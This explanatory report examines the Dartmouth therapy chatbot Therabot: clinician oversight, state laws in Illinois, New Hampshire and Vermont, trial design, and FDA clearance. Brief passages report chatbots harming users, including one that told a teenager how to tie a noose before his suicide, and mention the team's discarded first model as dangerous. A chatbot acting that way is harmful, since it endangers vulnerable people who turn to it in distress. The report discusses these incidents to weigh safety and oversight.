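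Evidence from other chatbots is mixed. In the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off at least one automated alert. A clinician reviewed every alert promptly, and none was serious enough to need a phone call. That suggests a manageable workload, but the researchers had excluded people at higher risk, and the alert count doesn't include cases the classifier missed. *Barriers and Facilitators* found that 21 of 27 studies reported inadequate crisis detection, so a developer's assurance isn't enough. That figure is the share of studies that raised the problem, not the share of crises that chatbots miss, and the studies' methods and sizes differed widely.

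Therabot achieved its safety record in the trial with a team reading every message, so the record doesn't show that Therabot would be as safe with a smaller team that responds only when paged. A good next step would be to let the classifiers decide when to page staff, while other clinicians read every message soon afterward and count what the classifiers missed.

### Clinician review in state law

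Several states have considered how closely a clinician must be involved. Illinois enacted HB 1806 in 2025. According to Citizens Count's *Should NH restrict the use of AI in mental health practice*, as of March 2026 the law let clinicians use AI for work such as notes and scheduling, but barred AI from communicating therapeutically with clients or making treatment plans that a professional hadn't reviewed and approved.

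Jacobson objected that Illinois gave developers no clear way to prove their apps' safety and effectiveness. The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025) reports that he accepted that lawmakers "want to protect folks" but said the existing system was failing people. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois law, replied that today's chatbots don't solve the shortage of providers. Deborah Warner testified to New Hampshire lawmakers that the law had forced Dartmouth researchers to stop working with the University of Chicago on AI tools meant to widen access to care.

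In 2026, New Hampshire, Dartmouth's home state, considered a similar bill, SB 640, which treated AI therapy as a form of unlicensed practice. ATA Action (2026), a trade group for telehealth companies, wrote that the Illinois law appeared to have inspired it. Jacobson spoke against the original draft at a Senate hearing in January. He said that its review requirements "turn scalable care back into unscalable care exactly at the moment we need scale." He also said that the draft wouldn't stop teenagers from downloading AI models to their phones but would punish developers and clinicians who used tested tools responsibly.

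He also wrote an op-ed about the bill, according to the Geisel School of Medicine (2026). In an interview about such laws, he agreed that these systems "need to be designed to mitigate the risks." He has a business interest in the outcome because he and Heinz co-founded the company Therabot Labs, according to Dartmouth News' *Brian Pogue and Nick Jacobson to Receive Innovation Awards* (2026).

Senator Howard Pearl, the bill's sponsor, argued that AI tools can have tragic consequences, including suicide, and that only licensed professionals have the training to treat people safely and ethically. The director of the New Hampshire chapter of the National Association of Social Workers agreed, saying that "the risks towards consumers are too high." She said that AI lacks the critical thinking to give sound therapy, and cited the case of a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot explained how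 to tie a noose.

Candido makes the related point that a clinician has a duty to act in the patient's best interests and an app doesn't. Pearl compared AI to the tractor, which replaced the horse but left the farmer driving. The comparison suits his case quite well, because a farmer with a tractor can work far more land. By the rough figures above, a clinician who read every message could also look after far more people than one who gave all the therapy in person. "Unscalable" is too strong a word for this kind of oversight, unless a clinician must approve each reply before the user sees it. Then someone who wrote at 3 a.m. would have to wait for a clinician, and Therabot would lose much of its advantage over a weekly appointment.

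The New Hampshire Psychological Association opposed the bill for other reasons. Its president told the Senate that the draft might stop clinicians from offering patients even a sleep app, because they couldn't take full responsibility for data held by the app's developer. The Senate then amended the bill. The new text, reproduced in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *SB640 (2026) Detail* (2026), still barred AI from giving therapy without a licensed professional's involvement, with a penalty of $10,000 per violation. But it let professionals use tools that had FDA authorization or complied with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, as long as they exercised "due diligence."

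The association still objected in its letter to the House (NHPA, 2026), arguing that the bill didn't define due diligence and made clinicians answer for software they couldn't control, when developers should be responsible. It added that complying with a privacy law doesn't make a chatbot safe in a crisis. It also argued that user agreements and disclaimers would keep the products most people use, such as ChatGPT, outside the bill. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, of whom about 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. The association asked lawmakers to drop everything except a broader study commission.

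The New Hampshire General Court's official docket, *relative to the use of artificial intelligence to provide services* (2026), records an 11–1 committee vote against the whole bill and its defeat in the House on May 14, 2026. Valley News reported that the bill went into a study committee, but the docket doesn't show one, and the commission that the Senate had proposed was part of the defeated bill. A separate bill for a commission on AI, SB 657, failed the same month, according to DeWitt, Rains and Skipworth's *Campus carry, kratom, and classroom clinics* (2026).

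Vermont passed a law, H.816, which took effect when the governor signed it on June 17, 2026. Representative Daisy Berbeco introduced it after hearing of people who harmed themselves when they used chatbots. She wanted to balance innovation with patient safety, Seven Days reported, and another supporter, Representative Alyssa Black, said that clinicians could still use AI as long as licensed providers delivered the care. Rick Barnett of the Vermont Psychological Association had concerns about the bill, according to *Bills to regulate AI ‘therapy’ may miss the mark* (Souter, 2026).

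Under the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), a company can't offer mental health services to the public unless a mental health professional provides them. A professional may use AI tools that comply with HIPAA but must review and approve "any mental health services." Valley News interprets this as requiring review before the advice reaches a patient. The text doesn't specify the timing, or whether a professional must approve each message or only the general course of treatment. The level of approval required matters a great deal for Therabot, because a clinician who approved a plan and checked the transcripts once a week could supervise hundreds of people, while one who approved every message would have to be available whenever a user wrote.

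The Vermont law also covers products with FDA authorization, which a professional must prescribe or recommend. In his slides for the FDA, Jacobson calls a prescription requirement "an insurmountable utilization bottleneck." Writing a prescription takes a clinician much less time than reading transcripts, so the bottleneck is mainly getting the first appointment. "Insurmountable" seems wrong for Vermont, where that appointment is easier to get because the law counts peer support specialists and drug counselors, as well as doctors and psychologists, as mental health professionals. A peer supporter's recommendation would satisfy the rule, but it would still exclude people who won't talk to anyone about their mental health, whom a chatbot might otherwise reach.

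Jacobson accepts oversight in principle. The same slides list human oversight and a record of conversations that others can audit among the conditions for approving a chatbot. He wants the developer to provide the oversight, whereas the Vermont law assigns it to each user's clinician. The developer's staff can watch many users at once and correct the software when they find a fault. A clinician who knows the patient is better placed to notice when the chatbot's advice conflicts with the rest of the treatment, which is why Candido asks his patients to tell him if they use a chatbot. But for people without a therapist, the developer's staff may be the only people providing oversight.

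Vermont's law exempts research that an ethics board has approved, so Jacobson's team can still test Therabot there. The state's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council must report to lawmakers by January 15, 2027, on how to regulate mental health professionals' use of AI.

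## Further trials and the route to public release

Jacobson didn't think one trial was enough to release Therabot to the public. In April 2025 he said on What's Your Problem? that he wanted "at least one larger trial" first. He said the team's next trial would compare Therabot with human therapists, so it could also serve as the larger trial. The team had applied for funding but didn't have it yet. He told The Dartmouth that he wanted to use the results to get FDA clearance and then make Therabot more widely available.

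### What a comparison with therapists would take

Jacobson expects the head-to-head trial to show that Therabot is non-inferior to therapists, meaning that its results are not worse than theirs by more than a margin the researchers set. For depression, Therabot users improved by 3.7 points more than the waitlist group. If therapists do about as well, researchers might set the margin at half of that benefit, or about 1.9 points.

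Therabot would pass only if its average shortfall against the therapists, plus the margin of error, stayed below 1.9 points. With 330 participants, the margin of error would be about 1.3 points. Therabot would therefore pass if it finished half a point behind, since the true gap would be 1.8 points at worst, but fail if it finished a full point behind.

| Trial for depression | Gap the trial must be able to rule out or detect | Participants needed |
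|---|---|---|
| Therabot against a waitlist | 3.7 points | about 80 |
| Therabot against therapists, losing at most half the benefit | 1.9 points | about 330 |
| Therabot against therapists, losing at most a third of the benefit | 1.2 points | about 740 |

Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. These estimates assume a standard deviation of 6 points and an 80% chance of a clear result, and the last two rows also assume that Therabot and the therapists are equally good. Dropouts would raise the numbers, as would testing anxiety and eating disorders separately. The team needs outside money partly because even the smaller comparison would require 16 sessions of therapy for each of 165 people, more than two therapists could provide in a year of full-time work.

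Running this kind of trial carelessly also favors Therabot. If the therapists are poor or their patients skip sessions, the two groups end up with similar results, and Therabot can pass without being very effective. The result would be informative only if the therapists' patients improved about as much as patients in earlier trials of therapy.

### Studies since the first trial

By July 2026, Therabot was in several trials in different clinical settings, some finishing and others about to start, according to Dartmouth. The university didn't name them. The team doesn't appear to have registered a head-to-head trial or announced funding for one.

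Jacobson told Hepburn that his team had trials under way in substance use disorders. One tests Therabot-CALM, a version for people who have cannabis use disorder along with depression or anxiety. The registry entry, Dartmouth College's *Use of a Generative AI (Gen-AI) Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression*, describes a pilot with 15 adults and no comparison group. Participants give two interviews about what they want from the app, use it for four weeks, and then give a third interview. The researchers adjust the chatbot during the study.

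The pilot began in April 2025, and Dartmouth College planned to finish it by the end of that year. It was still recruiting in September, and the team doesn't appear to have published results. The pilot is meant to prepare for a full randomized trial, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health.

With fifteen participants, the pilot can show whether the app is usable, but it can hardly show whether it works. It also excludes anyone at moderate or high risk of suicide, so it will add little evidence on how Therabot handles a crisis. It does address the overlapping disorders that first drew Jacobson to generative AI. If Therabot can treat them together, the later trial should show it.

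### Who would own Therabot and pay for it

In the April 2025 podcast, Goldstein remarked that Jacobson wasn't making a company and had no money at stake. Jacobson didn't correct him, but he later named philanthropy, a nonprofit and "some kind of for-profit structure" as possible ways to release Therabot. He said the for-profit option would be meant to reach more people, "not for me to make money." The following month, AFP reported that Heinz thought rushing for profit would compromise safety. Both men preferred caution to profit, but neither promised to keep Therabot non-commercial.

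They have since founded Therabot Labs, LLC, which Dartmouth describes as a way to "ultimately roll out the technology" under clinical standards for monitoring safety and outcomes. An LLC is usually a business, though a nonprofit can own one. Dartmouth doesn't appear to have published details of what rights the company has to the software or who would share in any profits.

Founding a company is a reasonable way to get software out of a university. But it gives the founders a stake in the head-to-head trial, which makes it more important for an independent team to run the trial, or at least analyze it. By Goldstein's account, Jacobson had no such stake in 2025.

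Insurers are an obvious source of revenue, but they may want the FDA's approval first. Bradley Karlin, of the federal research agency ARPA-H, told an FDA advisory committee in November 2025 that insurers tended to cover prescription digital treatments with FDA clearance. They did not yet cover chatbots that work without a clinician, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Jacobson opposes a prescription requirement, although it could lead insurers to cover Therabot.

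### FDA clearance

Jacobson presented his slides at that meeting, on November 6, 2025. He had ten minutes, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Agenda* (2025).

Seven months earlier, Jacobson had planned to seek clearance for Therabot. Now he argued that reviewing one product at a time was too slow for a technology that improves within months, and would "almost guarantee" that a product was obsolete by the time it reached patients. He urged the FDA to review organizations instead. When a committee member asked who should check a chatbot for changes in its behavior over time, Jacobson said developers should keep testing it themselves, while the FDA audits how they do so.

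Therabot's history supports both sides of this argument. The same team built the dangerous first model and the one that did well in the trial, so a review of the team alone couldn't have distinguished the two models. But the team also caught the danger and discarded the first model, which is the kind of conduct a review of organizations is meant to check for.

The FDA has already explored assessing software companies as well as their products, in a pilot program called Pre-Cert. It ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that it would need new powers from Congress. One speaker at the November meeting asked it to revisit the idea. Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, suggested a process modeled on how the health system credentials clinicians. Reviewers would evaluate the development team and also read transcripts or simulated conversations. That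 seems better than reviewing the organization alone, because someone outside the company would read what the chatbot writes.

In his slides, Jacobson also makes a more conventional request, listing features that a purpose-built chatbot should have for approval, including expert-reviewed training data and controls on later updates. The FDA already lets developers get certain future changes authorized in advance through a predetermined change control plan. New training dialogues might fit such a plan, but replacing the whole underlying language model, as Jacobson's team has done, looks like a harder case.

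Heinz is more pessimistic. In August 2026 he told Valley News that he didn't think Therabot would ever win FDA approval, because the agency is used to products that are "fixed in time." He couldn't say when, or whether, Therabot would reach the market. Jacobson has made much the same complaint about the FDA, but he doesn't appear to have said publicly that Therabot will never be approved.

The advisory committee's views suggest that clearance would be difficult even if updates weren't a problem. The FDA asked the committee to consider a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who weren't in therapy, which is close to what Jacobson has in mind. Members agreed it could widen access and shorten waits. But they wanted trials with stronger comparisons than a waitlist, evidence on how patients function as well as on their symptoms, and a count of the dangerous messages the software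 misses. They also wanted testing to begin under clinicians' oversight.

The committee considered a version available without a prescription much riskier. It considered the riskiest version to be a chatbot that diagnoses and treats several conditions with no clinician involved. Jacobson wants Therabot to treat overlapping conditions and reach people who have no clinician, which puts it close to that highest-risk case. But Therabot wouldn't have to diagnose anyone, which removes one of the committee's main concerns.

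The FDA has moved slowly since then. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on regulating medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the paper drew hundreds of comments from patients, providers and companies. Some lawyers doubted the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a policy of letting medical AI reach patients before it has been proved safe, but it's unclear whether therapy chatbots would qualify.

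According to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page on an app maker's website, the FDA had authorized 1,614 devices that use AI by late September 2026, but none was a generative AI product for a mental health condition. In July the agency cleared Motivista, a prescription app for certain symptoms of schizophrenia, but it is not conversational AI and treats one narrow problem. An app that talks freely about anything is much harder to define as a treatment for one such problem.

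If Heinz is right, the team could keep Therabot in research or sell it as a wellness product that doesn't claim to treat any disorder. Slingshot AI has taken the second approach with Ash. Its psychologist Thomas Hull told the committee that the app repeatedly tells users that it can't diagnose and that they must pair it with professional care. People without a therapist can't follow that instruction. If the team sold Therabot as a wellness product, they would also have to stop claiming that it treats people and has a trial behind it, the claim that most clearly separates it from its competitors.

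### How many people already use general-purpose chatbots

Jacobson's main argument against delay is that general-purpose chatbots are already treating people without clinical testing or oversight. He estimates that roughly half of "clinical populations" use them, based on a 2025 survey by Rousmaniere and colleagues. If the survey sampled only people with a disorder who already use AI, the share among everyone with a disorder would be far lower than half.

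A broader survey points to a much lower number. In May 2026 the University of New Hampshire asked the state's residents about AI, and only 4% said they used it for therapy or companionship, Valley News reported. If New Hampshire is typical, and all of those users were among the 23% of adults with a mental illness, they would make up about 17% of that group.

The two figures may measure different things. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to get through a panic attack might call that a general question, and some people won't admit to a pollster that they confide in a chatbot. New Hampshire is also one small state. Still, "roughly half" is probably too high for everyone with a mental illness, and Jacobson should say more clearly which population he means.

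His argument still holds at the lower figure, because four percent of American adults is more than ten million people, none of whom is using Therabot. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, Heinz thinks their turn to general-purpose models has made purpose-built tools more necessary than when the project began. Jacobson also warned the FDA that strict rules for developers who seek approval would reward companies that avoid making medical claims. Those companies could keep serving millions of distressed people with no clinical obligations.

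### Releasing Therabot sooner or testing it longer

The case for a faster release starts from Jacobson's own standard, that Therabot only has to be better than nothing. The first trial suggests that it is, and a person with no therapist gains little from learning whether it is also as good as a therapist. If one in a hundred of the 29.5 million untreated adults would use it, each year of delay would deny 295,000 people a chance at the improvement seen in the trial.

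That overstates the harm of waiting, because some of them would talk to ChatGPT in the meantime and might get much of the same benefit. It also assumes that untreated people would respond as well as the trial's volunteers did. A release wouldn't necessarily draw people away from the chatbots already on their phones.

The main argument for waiting is that small trials can miss rare harms. If Therabot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, a trial with 106 users would have about a 90% chance of missing it. At the same rate, 295 people would be harmed among 295,000 users. The head-to-head trial wouldn't help much, since a version with 165 Therabot users would still have about an 85% chance of missing such a harm.

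Several speakers at the FDA meeting wanted more evidence before release. Michael Abrams, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, warned that companies could use an FDA authorization to defend themselves when their chatbots hurt someone. Brooke Trainum, of the American Psychiatric Association, said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment, and worried that chatbots would divert people from treatments that work. Her first claim understates the evidence from a randomized trial with 210 participants. Her worry about diversion matters less for people who have no treatment, though some of them might otherwise have kept looking for a therapist.

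Although Jacobson is not rushing toward public release, he told the committee not to expect perfection from therapy chatbots. He compared them with self-driving cars, which people judge against human drivers, and said that developers should bear most of the responsibility when their tools directly cause harm.

Jacobson is going slowly more because of safety than because he doubts that Therabot works. In a New York Times article quoted in the Geisel School of Medicine's *Are A.I. Therapy Chatbots Safe to Use?*, he called the evidence for its effectiveness "strong" and said the team was now focused on a "highly careful, safety-conscious" way of making it available. On *What's Your Problem?* he agreed that the worst outcome would be for Therabot to contribute to someone's death. In July 2026 he told Dartmouth that it's easy to produce a chatbot that "looks great at first glance," and that his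 team had taken "the slower road."

This is a good reason to keep testing, but a larger supervised study would do more for people without a therapist than the head-to-head trial. It could give 10,000 people access while the team collected evidence. With that many users, a harm that affects one in a thousand would show up about ten times. At the first trial's rate, the study would also produce about 1,400 safety cases, enough to measure how many the risk classifiers miss. At an estimated 780 users per clinician, reading every message would take about 13 full-time clinicians, plus extra staff for nights and weekends. Arean made a similar recommendation to the FDA, calling for trials that test a treatment under realistic conditions and funding that lets safe tools expand in stages.

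Delay is also a problem for Therabot itself, because its first trial used language models from 2023 and general-purpose chatbots have changed since. In mid-2025, Hepburn typed a message from a sample Therabot crisis conversation into several of these chatbots, as described in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*. ChatGPT and Claude offered crisis resources and asked a follow-up question, which is close to what Jacobson wants Therabot to do. One message is a very small test. But if the big companies keep improving how their chatbots handle distress, Therabot's safety advantage will shrink before its release, and the delay will do less harm.
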